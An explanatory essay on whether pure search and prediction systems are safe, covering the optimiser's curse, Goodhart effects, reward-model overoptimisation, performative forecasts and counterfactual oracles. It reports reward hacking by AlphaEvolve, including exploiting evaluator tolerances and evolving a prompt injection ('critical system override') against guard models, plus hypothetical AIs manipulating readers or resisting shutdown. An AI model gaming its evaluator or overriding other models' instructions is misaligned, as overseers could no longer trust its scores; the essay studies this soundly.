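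The solver with the world's dynamics raises the same difficulty, since someone has to keep its formula up to date. Skalse's commenters were also unsure whether it is an optimizer_2. The commenter who proposed the case initially said that it would look like one. When another asked about a solver that finds plans without executing them, he answered that this seemed more like an optimizer_1, and that a solver acting in the world seemed like both.

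A plan might not steer anything in Flint's sense even when a machine executes it. If a parked van blocks a street on the robot's route and the plan doesn't allow for it, the robot keeps following its list of turns and the parcel never arrives. The robot can recover only if the plan includes a branch for blocked streets or something calls the solver again from the robot's new position.

The gradient-descent program follows the local slope, like the rolling ball in LessWrong's example. An observer can predict that it will end near √2 by supposing that it aims there, but following its steps is nearly as easy. The same is true of the thermostat, because its rule is so simple. Supposing that a system has a goal is most useful when the system is hard to simulate and its results are reliable. This is a good test of whether talk of goals helps an observer, but the answer changes with the observer's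 ability to simulate the machine, so it is a poor test of what the machine will do.

None of these definitions requires an agent to have a drive. The thermostat steers the room's temperature without wanting the room to be warm. The solver with the puzzle isn't an optimizer_2, or an agent in the causal sense, because its formula doesn't describe its surroundings and nothing executes its answers. Step 2 is therefore true of many search procedures, but not for the reason the argument gives. The real reason may stop applying when someone supplies a different formula or connects the output to a machine, even though the algorithm stays the same.

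### Whether every running solver already acts on the world

All of this assumes that a solver can run without steering its surroundings. Skalse anticipated the objection that a computer is a physical object with no sharp boundary between its inside and its outside, so an optimizer_1 may simply be an optimizer_2 with a target inside the computer.

One commenter on Skalse's post defended this view, arguing that a satisfiability algorithm is a mathematical abstraction and that only a physical process in a chip runs. People identify that process with the algorithm because its states correspond to the algorithm's steps. The process rearranges the matter around it until that matter encodes an answer, so it optimises its environment. Keeping its effects inside the chip is an engineering problem, and the engineering may fail. The commenter mentioned unintended side effects and a gradual widening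 of what the system does, and concluded that every optimizer_1 is an optimizer_2.

Skalse answers with an example of two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. The second isn't simply a more powerful version of the first, which might even be the better solver. If both count as optimizer_2, the term no longer captures the difference that matters for safety.

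Another participant in the discussion argued that every running computer changes its surroundings somehow, but an optimizer_2 has to systematically bring about a particular state of them. For example, a program that looks for the shortest tour of a list of cities warms the room as it runs, but it doesn't score tours by how much they warm the room.

Flint's definition shows what is right in the objection. Both of Skalse's computers can be optimising systems with a correct answer in memory as the target, but they differ in the range of disturbances they can overcome. The first may recover if someone overwrites its current estimate, but not if someone unplugs it. The second may recover from the overwriting and also prevent the unplugging, which it can do only by affecting people. The objection is wrong to distinguish the two kinds of optimiser by where the target is, because the second computer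 can steer its surroundings to get a result in its own memory.

Skalse's example is also limited, because it shows that the two computers are different but not that an engineer who sets out to build the first will never end up with the second. He accepted in the discussion that the distinction can be "leaky" and said that people should examine how leaky it is in each case. A participant on his side added that calling a box a pure solver does not imply that it is safe.

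The objection shows that a mathematical description of a program cannot guarantee what the machine running it will do. The machine draws power, gives off heat and may emit radio waves, none of which appear in the algorithm. But this does not show that every solver steers its surroundings, because a solver steers towards a side effect only if that effect influences which candidate wins. The warmth of the room has no such influence on a program that scores tours by adding up distances from a fixed table.

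Some scoring rules can favour subroutines that act on the outside world. One commenter described a program that improves its own search by choosing whichever subroutine will deliver the answer soonest. That might be a subroutine that signals a nearby router, buys extra hardware over the internet and has it installed. The commenter suggested instead scoring subroutines with a fixed formula that estimates running time from the code, so that acquiring hardware wouldn't improve a subroutine's score, however much time the hardware saved.

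## Why the best-scoring answer can do harm that nobody intended

A search for high scores tends to find candidates that the scoring rule overrates. If a route planner's map shows a closed bridge as open, every route over the bridge looks quicker than it is, and the planner becomes more likely to return one of them. A driver who picks roads at random will seldom run into a mistake that affects one road in a thousand. Step 3 of the argument is that a search procedure's answers carry no danger beyond ordinary error, such as a wrong map or a misread question. This treats errors as bad luck, when the search itself can make them more likely to affect the answer.

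### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value get less than the estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. The trip that looks best is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

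A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let V be a candidate's true value and E the error in its score, so that the proxy score is

U = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A solver scores 1,000 candidates and returns the one with the highest U.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.414.
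2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest score averages 3.24 × 1.414, or 4.58.
3. V and E vary equally, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winner's expected value is 4.58 / 2, or 2.29.

The other 2.29 is error. A solver that could see the true values would return a candidate worth 3.24 on average.

This is disappointing but harmless. A candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average, so the search has still helped, and a longer search helps more. With a million candidates, the highest score averages about 6.88 and the winner's value about 3.44.

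*Embedded Agency* classifies the optimiser's curse as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It says this form appears to be the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies a correction. In the example, the correction halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate still wins. The correction can change which candidate wins only when some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.4 and moves ahead.

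Demski and Garrabrant add that the full Bayesian calculation is often too computationally demanding to carry out. Alex Turner argues that the correction also depends on assumptions about how values and errors are distributed, and that a search over a very wide space will tend to find candidates for which those assumptions are badly wrong.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result above assumes a normal distribution, under which very large errors are extremely rare. A candidate that scores 10 most likely has a value near 5 and an error near 5. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are still uncommon, but far less rare, and one huge error can produce a high score by itself.

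Suppose values stay standard normal, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x of 1 or more. Among 1,000 candidates, on average one has an error above 32 and two have errors above 22, while hardly any have a value above 3. So the candidate with the largest error usually wins, and its value is little better than that of a candidate picked at random. The winner's value averages about 0.08, compared with 2.29 before. With a million candidates, that average falls to about 0.003, so searching longer gives a worse result even though the winning score is far higher.

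*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version. Suppose value and error are independent, the value has a finite mean, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's. The error must also be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something very large, one of them usually supplied nearly all of it. Then, as the threshold t rises,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V]

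The expected value of a candidate with an extremely high score is no better than that of a candidate chosen at random.

A random candidate may be harmless, so this theorem alone doesn't imply disaster. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the error depends on the true value. The expected value of the top-scoring candidates can then fall without limit, even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of value. For example, if a candidate is worth −100 and its error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the error can still raise its score to +100 about once in 40,000 times. If the set contains enough of these disastrous candidates and few that are truly worth 100, most of the highest-scoring candidates will be disastrous.

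Which case applies depends on the evaluator and the candidates. Sums of many small measurement errors tend to follow a roughly normal distribution, but a bug that awards a million points to a malformed input does not produce errors like that. *On Goodhart's law* also warns that algorithms which change their surroundings, such as recommendation systems on social networks, may create heavy-tailed errors through feedback.

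### Wishes and plans

The candidates so far have been numbers. Plans can go wrong in many more ways, and a scoring rule for plans leaves out most of what people care about. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes this point with an imaginary machine called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and works by resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user wants to rescue his mother from a burning building. The machine doesn't accept English, so he identifies her with a photograph and asks for her distance from the centre of the building to increase. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building.

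The machine has worked perfectly, and the outcome scores well by the rule its user supplied. The user would have rejected this outcome at once, but his rule didn't say that his mother should be alive. He could add that condition, then one about injuries, then one about the firefighters. Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if the machine granting it shares the user's whole standard for judging outcomes. The harm in the story doesn't depend on the machine having a drive, and Veedrac's later essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) likewise attributes the danger to the search for optimal answers.

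A current language model would rate an explosion as something the user doesn't want, so it could score outcomes much better than a measure of distance could. This solves the problem in the story as told, but the language model is then the evaluator, and its scores have to be reliable for whatever candidates the search finds.

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong imagined people with good judgement inspecting possible future worlds that an AI has modelled in detail, and choosing the one they like best. They can examine only some features of each world, so a thorough search for the most attractive one will favour "marketing worlds", which do extremely well on those features and may be poor elsewhere. The search may also find "siren worlds", which something has deliberately arranged to look wonderful and hide how bad they are. Worlds that really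 are good are at a disadvantage because they have to spend some of their resources on things the inspectors never see. Armstrong's remedy was to search less thoroughly and accept a world that is good enough.

Turner and Garrett Baker generalised this worry in 2022. They compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One values working hard, while the other wants only to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but the second child gradually learns what affects her ratings. For example, his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unwittingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. A sufficiently clever version of this child might find an argument, or even a pattern of scribbles, that makes her rating enormous, whereas the first child has no reason to look for one.

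Turner argues that a program that picks the highest-scoring of all possible plans is in the second child's position, whatever the score measures. An evaluator can make mistakes even when its goal is simpler than human values. If it counts the diamonds that will exist in a hundred years, the highest-scoring plan may be to produce a great many diamonds that last only until the count. Turner personally estimated a roughly 95% chance that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against the intelligent system searching for its weaknesses.

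Turner accepts an exception to his criticism. An objective could award 1 to a single plan that someone has written out in full, and 0 to every other plan. No unintended plan can score well under this objective, but the search returns only the plan its user already had. The difficulty arises when people want a plan they could not have specified themselves. Turner also thinks that developers can avoid the problem, because intelligent systems don't have to search every plan. People usually compare a few plans that occur to them, and their mistakes in doing so are mostly small. His criticism therefore applies to exhaustive search, and much less to a planner that compares a few plans.

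### Searches that returned exploits

These arguments rest on imagined machines, but real searches have returned similar answers for decades. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to designs and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm connected transistors on a physical board and scored each circuit on the signal it produced. The board had no capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the rhythm. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio. It used the tracks on the board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them.

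The genetic algorithm had no world model and no representation of a radio. It scored physical circuits in a laboratory, so the computers in the room affected the scores even though nobody listed them as components. The circuit did what the score measured, but it would have been useless in a room without computers.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such a failure grows with the amount of search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as a proxy for those preferences. Because human ratings are expensive, they used ratings from a large "gold" reward model instead, and trained smaller proxy models on them. In one procedure, which is the simplest form of search, a language model wrote n answers to each question and the program returned the one with the highest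 proxy score.

As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score closely followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. When n = 1,000, d is about 2.4. The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The formula peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point more search makes the answers worse. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks. The experiment measured disagreement between two models, so it doesn't show exactly when people would have started to dislike the answers.

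More recent examples come from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for high-scoring computer programs. A language model writes variations on existing programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the next round starts from the high scorers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

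The mathematicians also saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon". One of them, Terence Tao, describes in *math discovery at scale* (2025) a search for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four others. The evaluator accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve placed many corners in almost the same spot, so the distances differed by less than that margin.

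A logic puzzle produced a stranger result. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. The three guards are an angel who always tells the truth, a devil who always lies, and a gatekeeper who answers truthfully only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Georgiev and colleagues had cheap language models play the guards, and scored each program by its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

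AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because their convoluted wording confused the guard models. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs replaced the logic with attempts to manipulate the guards. One told a guard that a system error had occurred and that the guard must temporarily act as the angel, which earned $103. The final version announced a "critical system override" that suspended the guards' personalities, and it earned the full $110.

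The puzzle's objective was average winnings, and the final program won the most. As with the radio, the search found a feature of the evaluator that its designers had not meant to include. But this case is weaker evidence about searches without motives. Random changes produced the radio, whereas AlphaEvolve's variations came from a language model that explicitly proposed a "prompt injection", an attack that overrides another model's instructions. The attack may have come from the language model's knowledge of such tricks, and the scoring may only have kept it in the search.

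Mathematicians and engineers now expect these failures. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three mathematical problems, warns that repeated program search tends to get stuck or exploit loopholes unless the scores change smoothly as candidates improve. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, lists rounding errors and leaked test data among the causes of falsely high scores. It recommends rejecting programs that use certain commands, running each program twice to check that the results match, and testing the best-scoring programs on data the search never used.

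### Whether people can check the answers

None of these exploits hurt anyone. In the mathematical cases, researchers noticed the exploit in the answers and repaired the evaluator. Tao recommends exact arithmetic instead of rounded numbers, and scoring rules that use the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. His group applied the second idea to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks a sofa's position only at certain moments might miss it passing through a wall in between, so the group counted only the parts of a sofa that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. With that rule, the search found a sofa whose area was within 0.02% of the best known.

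Checked answers can also be valuable outside mathematics. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is short enough for engineers to read. AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit, which had to pass separate verification before anyone would use it. These cases partly support the defender of step 3, because best-scoring answers do no harm if a reliable check catches the bad ones before anyone acts on them.

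But reliable checks exist only for some questions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that acceptance by a sound verifier is strong evidence for a proof or an algorithm, but that this method works only in fields that have such verifiers. No such verifier exists for a plan to reform a health service.

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky argued that the design for a tool assumes four abilities without saying how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding plans and explaining the result. Explaining the result may be as hard as the other three. A chess program's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted.

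Requiring plans to be understandable, which is the obvious fix, may not prevent such harm. Yudkowsky gave an example adapted from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies with an easily understood report that death is near and unavoidable. It has predicted that the patient will believe the report and commit suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The example works only if the objective takes account of what the patient does after reading the report, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. He argued that programmers would have to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into an exact objective before anyone could tell whether it was safe.

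A check also becomes somewhat less reliable when the search can adapt to it. If engineers reject a hundred exploits and rerun the search after each rejection, the winner is the first candidate they accept, so their mistakes have become part of the scoring rule. Google Cloud's advice to test winners on unused data helps because the search could not have adapted to those data. Similarly, Turner accepts the common claim that judging a plan is generally easier than producing one, but rejects it for cases where the system producing the plans has information about how the judge works and selects plans for their effect on the judge.

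### Narrow answers and bounded tasks

Another way to defend step 3 is to restrict the answers so tightly that even the worst one is harmless. If the airport planner can return only one of three roads, its worst answer would only make somebody late. A planner that returns 300 words of free text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has about 10 to the power of 1,200 candidate answers. Some would be instructions for causing a catastrophe, and others would be persuasive lies. Turner agrees that the problem of misleading candidates should be mild when the set of actions is small.

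Georgiev and colleagues used a restriction of this sort in another experiment. AlphaEvolve had to evolve programs that identify hidden mathematical functions, and the programs could pay to question a cheap language model that had the answer. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but certain phrasings led it to include the formula in its reply, and the best programs evolved to extract it quickly. The researchers then allowed the model to reply only "yes" or "no", and counted anything else as "yes", so the formula could no longer appear in a reply. This also made the replies less useful, because the model often answered difficult questions wrongly and could no longer explain its answers.

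Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) goes further and argues that strong optimisation can make systems safer. Optimising something for one task usually removes its ability to do others. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, and an efficient translation program can't plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would use resources without improving any translation. Drexler concludes that stronger optimisation reduces risk if the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalises both resource use and side effects that matter to people.

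His argument is mainly about how developers optimise an AI system, but it partly applies, indirectly, to the answers the system returns. A delivery planner whose objective covers one afternoon gains nothing from a plan whose benefits arrive next year, and if computing time is expensive, it has less opportunity to work out elaborate schemes. Stronger search is therefore not always more dangerous. A search for the extreme can produce something very limited, as the racing car shows.

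The second condition is harder to meet than the first. A clock is enough to check whether the afternoon is over, but a penalty for side effects requires a way to measure them, which is another proxy. The Outcome Pump's user would have been safe if his rule had included a large enough penalty for every consequence he cared about, but he could not list them all. Drexler suggests supplementing human oversight with machine learning that predicts what people would approve of. Such a predictor is also an evaluator, so a strong enough search could find plans for which it wrongly predicts approval. How much protection it gives depends on how wide a range of plans the search covers.

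### Sampling from good answers instead of taking the best

Jessica Taylor proposed a more general limit on search in 2016. Her quantilizer chooses at random among good answers instead of returning the best one. It needs a base distribution that people trust, such as the distribution of plans that human experts would write. If P(a) is the probability of answer a under that distribution, a quantilizer works as follows:

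1. Rank the possible answers by score.
2. Keep the best ones until their probabilities under P add up to a chosen fraction q.
3. Pick one of those at random, in proportion to P.

An answer that survives the second step has its probability divided by q, and every other answer gets a probability of 0. So no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If c(a) is the harm that answer a would do, where harm is never negative, it follows that

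expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

Suppose one expert plan in a million would cause a catastrophe. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a catastrophic plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This bound holds without anyone knowing which plans are catastrophic, and even if the objective gives all of them the top scores. In that case, an argmax would return a catastrophic plan every time.

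A quantilizer gives up some quality in return. In the normal example from the start of this section, a candidate from the top 1% is worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. In other cases, sampling more widely can actually raise the expected value. *On Goodhart's law* calculates that, for a certain thick-tailed kind of error, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller top fraction than

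√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about 14%.

Demski and Garrabrant find the method appealing because it requires trust only in the distribution as a whole, not in any single answer. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. Most random strings of commands to a robot do nothing, but that isn't enough to make them a trusted distribution, because nobody knows what the rare effective ones do. Human plans are a better candidate, but experts' records describe plans that other people could question and interrupt, and these might be less safe if a machine carried them out immediately.

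The bound also applies to each answer separately. A risk of one in 10,000 per answer becomes a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent answers. Choosing a larger q makes each answer safer, but it also brings the answers closer to what the experts would have written. This limits a quantilizer most when people want something new. If experts would think of a particular cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will return it at most once in ten million attempts.

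## Whether the score depends on the answer or on what the answer causes

A quantilizer limits how hard a search pushes towards high scores. Designers can also restrict what the score depends on. Suppose a program searches for a proof of a theorem, and a proof checker scores each candidate by whether every line follows from the lines before it. The score would be the same if nobody read the proof. Suppose instead that a mathematician scores each candidate by how convincing she finds it. A valid proof would score well, but so would an invalid one that misled her.

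The checker's score depends only on the answer itself, while the mathematician's rating depends on how the answer affects her. An answer can score higher by influencing people only if their reactions affect the score. This matters for step 3 of the argument because a program that only displays text can still do harm if its objective favours text with particular effects.

### Checking an objective with a causal diagram

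Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check an objective for this. They draw an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. The two ways of scoring a proof look like this:

proof → checker's score

proof → mathematician's opinion → her score

An *instrumental control incentive* on a quantity X exists when a system that decides optimally could change its expected score through X alone. To state this exactly, let U be the score and d some possible decision. Write U(X_d) for the score when X takes the value it would have after decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the system actually makes. The incentive exists if, given what the system has observed, every optimal way of deciding has

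E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. The mathematician's opinion lies on such a path, but nobody's opinion does in the checker's diagram.

One of their examples is a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program could gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make the user more predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Changes in the user's opinions then don't affect the score. The program still gains from any post whose clicks the model overestimates, so it can still exploit the evaluator's errors.

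The airport planner is a less obvious case because it scores routes by a consequence, the predicted travel time for a driver who follows the route. It calculates this score from the map before it displays anything, so the driver's reaction to the screen can't affect the score, and a misleading description of the route wouldn't improve it. That would change if developers tuned the planner to get good ratings from drivers. Even without such tuning, a planner scores plans by the effects they would have if someone carried them out, and those effects can be large.

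The diagrams show where an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that designers have to know the causal relationships. If a bug the designers didn't know about let a malformed file overwrite the proof checker's verdict, their diagram would be missing a path to the score.

### A forecast that changes the event

Suppose a program announces the probability p of a petrol shortage. Drivers who hear that a shortage is likely fill their tanks, which makes it more likely. Let the chance of a shortage after the announcement be

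q = 0.2 + 0.6p

Announcing a probability of 0 leaves a 20% chance of a shortage, and announcing 1 raises the chance to 80%. The program's penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the shortage happens and p² if it does not, where p is the announced probability. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster that cannot affect the event gets the best expected score by announcing the probability it believes.

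Only one announcement is still correct after people have heard it. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, and the expected squared error is then 0.25. If the program announces 1 instead, the shortage happens with probability 0.8, so the error is 0 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 0.20. Announcing 0 also gives 0.20. For any announcement, the expected error works out as

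0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, so the self-consistent forecast has the worst expected score, and a search over announcements returns 0 or 1.

The expected error is the squared gap between the announcement and the true chance q, plus q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable the event is. Announcing 1 adds 0.04 to the error through the gap but cuts the unpredictability from 0.25 to 0.16. The search returns a false forecast because announcing it makes the event easier to predict. The objective does not measure whether people want a shortage. If the chance were 0.25 + 0.6p, announcing 1 would have an expected error of 0.15, against 0.25 for announcing 0, so the search would always announce that a shortage is certain and make one 85% likely.

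The extremes score best here because the announcement has a strong effect. If the chance were 0.3 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would score best, but only because the example is symmetric. With 0.35 + 0.4p, the self-consistent forecast is about 0.58, but a forecast of 0.75 scores best.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that symmetric cases of this kind are exceptions. If the scoring rule is smooth and the relation between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no forecast short of complete certainty is both self-consistent and best-scoring. Other scoring rules can reduce the problem. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. In the original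 petrol example, a search using it would announce about 0.83 or 0.17, less extreme but still far from 0.5.

When an event has two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on it, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistency as the designer wants. They prove that this is impossible for forecasts over more than two outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

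A self-consistent forecast can also do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A program that minimises squared error will announce that a run is certain, which makes one about 95% likely. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best reassuring forecast. A search for accuracy alone would probably bring down the bank, because a near-certain run is slightly easier to predict than survival.

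### What training rewards

In these examples, something compares announcements by their effects, but developers more often train forecasters on records of past events. Suppose the petrol forecaster announces 0.9 every week for a long time. Shortages happen in 74% of weeks, so after retraining on the records it announces 0.74. The frequency then falls to 64.4%, and the next version announces 0.644. Each round of retraining multiplies the announcement's distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so after ten rounds the announcement is 0.502.

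Retraining ends at the forecast with the worst expected score because each round treats the recorded frequencies as fixed. No round compares them with the frequencies that announcing a different forecast would have produced.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a lender that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. In the petrol example, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal ones are 0 and 1.

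Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if small changes to the model have only limited effects on the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as their paper, reports that retraining also converges for generative models trained partly on their own output, as long as that output is a small enough share of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) adds related results for language models.

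Stable forecasts are not always good ones. In the bank example, retraining moves the forecast down to 10% if it starts just below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts just above. The starting point can therefore lead to a run even though nothing has searched for a way to cause one.

Choosing among forecasters by their past errors is a common extra step that can reward influence directly. Suppose a firm uses three forecasters in three similar cities. One always announces a 0.5 probability of a shortage, another 0.9, and the third 1. After some years, the firm keeps the one with the lowest error. Their expected errors are 0.25, 0.218 and 0.20, so the firm will tend to keep the forecaster that always announces a certain shortage. None of the three looked for ways to influence drivers. The firm rewarded influence by accident because it measured the errors after the forecasts had affected the outcomes.

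Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores how a trained predictor might come to manipulate people. It tells a story about a powerful prediction machine whose predictions might be self-fulfilling. Demski connects the story to inner optimisers, which are parts of a trained model that run their own searches. In a late episode, the machine deliberately shapes people's personalities at the expense of its short-term accuracy. Training that only corrects each prediction would penalise this, so the episode requires some part of the machine to optimise for later accuracy over the accuracy of the current prediction.

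Steven Byrnes recalls in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that he had hoped purely predictive training might be enough to make a general AI safe. His earlier post, *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, describes a way it could fail. The system learns to fill in hidden parts of data files, and someone then uses it interactively, so its outputs affect the data it sees next. If its world model comes to include this interaction, it may start to output manipulative answers.

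A commenter on the same post objected that the training method does not encourage this. Suppose the system outputs "Help I'm stuck in a GPU Factory" where the file contains something else. A reply to this message might make later text easier to predict, but the output itself is wrong, so training makes it less likely. The objection holds for a system that learns only from its error on each separate prediction. It does not apply to a program that chooses its present output partly to make its later ones more accurate, or to a firm that selects among forecasters, as in the three cities.

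### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring an oracle's answers so that readers cannot affect the score. Their oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it acts to get reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

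Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle writes down a forecast o of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. With a small probability, a mechanism erases the forecast before anyone can read it.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S.

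If I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

The forecast can influence people only when they read it, and in that case the reward is 0 whatever they do. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value it would expect if nobody read the forecast.

The drawback is that people read forecasts about a world in which nobody has read them. Suppose a petrol shortage has a 30% chance when no forecast appears. If the oracle's forecast of 30% is published, drivers react and the chance rises to 38%. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to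 zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones.

Sometimes people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants warnings that turn out to be false because people act on them. It also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the program uses for planning. This variant discards no real answers, but it relies on the model to predict correctly what would happen if nobody read them.

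The original design restricts the questions people can ask, because an automatic system has to grade the answers. The oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. That condition could be hard to enforce because, as *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes, building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist.

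A deeper criticism is that the argument covers only systems that pursue the specified reward. If training has given an oracle some other aim that extends beyond the current question, a reward of 0 does not remove its reason to influence readers. The automatic grader must also resist manipulation, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge.

Many answers are useful only because people read and act on them, such as a recommendation to a research funder about which project to support. For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest letting people read the oracle's answer but restricting it to a short list of answers they consider safe. The funder could support both the recommended project and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better the recommended project turns out. The oracle's answer can still affect its reward through what readers do, so this design relies on the short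 list for safety.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a broader design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. Its training objective would not depend on interactions with the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) develops the idea mathematically.

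Before training, a program converts the training sources into records that distinguish facts from claims. If a company has written that its product is safe, the program records that the company made this claim and treats the product's safety as a separate hypothesis. The aim is for the model to learn why people write what they write without learning to imitate them and picking up their goals.

A neural network called the Predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probabilities that follow from a fixed body of data and a prior (a starting assumption about which explanations are likely). Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant", so no part of it may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out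 the selection in the three cities, because developers may not choose between versions by comparing their errors after release. Developers may still add new outcomes to the data for a later training run, as in ordinary retraining.

The counterfactual oracle ignores the effects of its forecasts, but the Predictor has to model them. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for an announcement p that satisfies

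p = Q(event | the system announces p)

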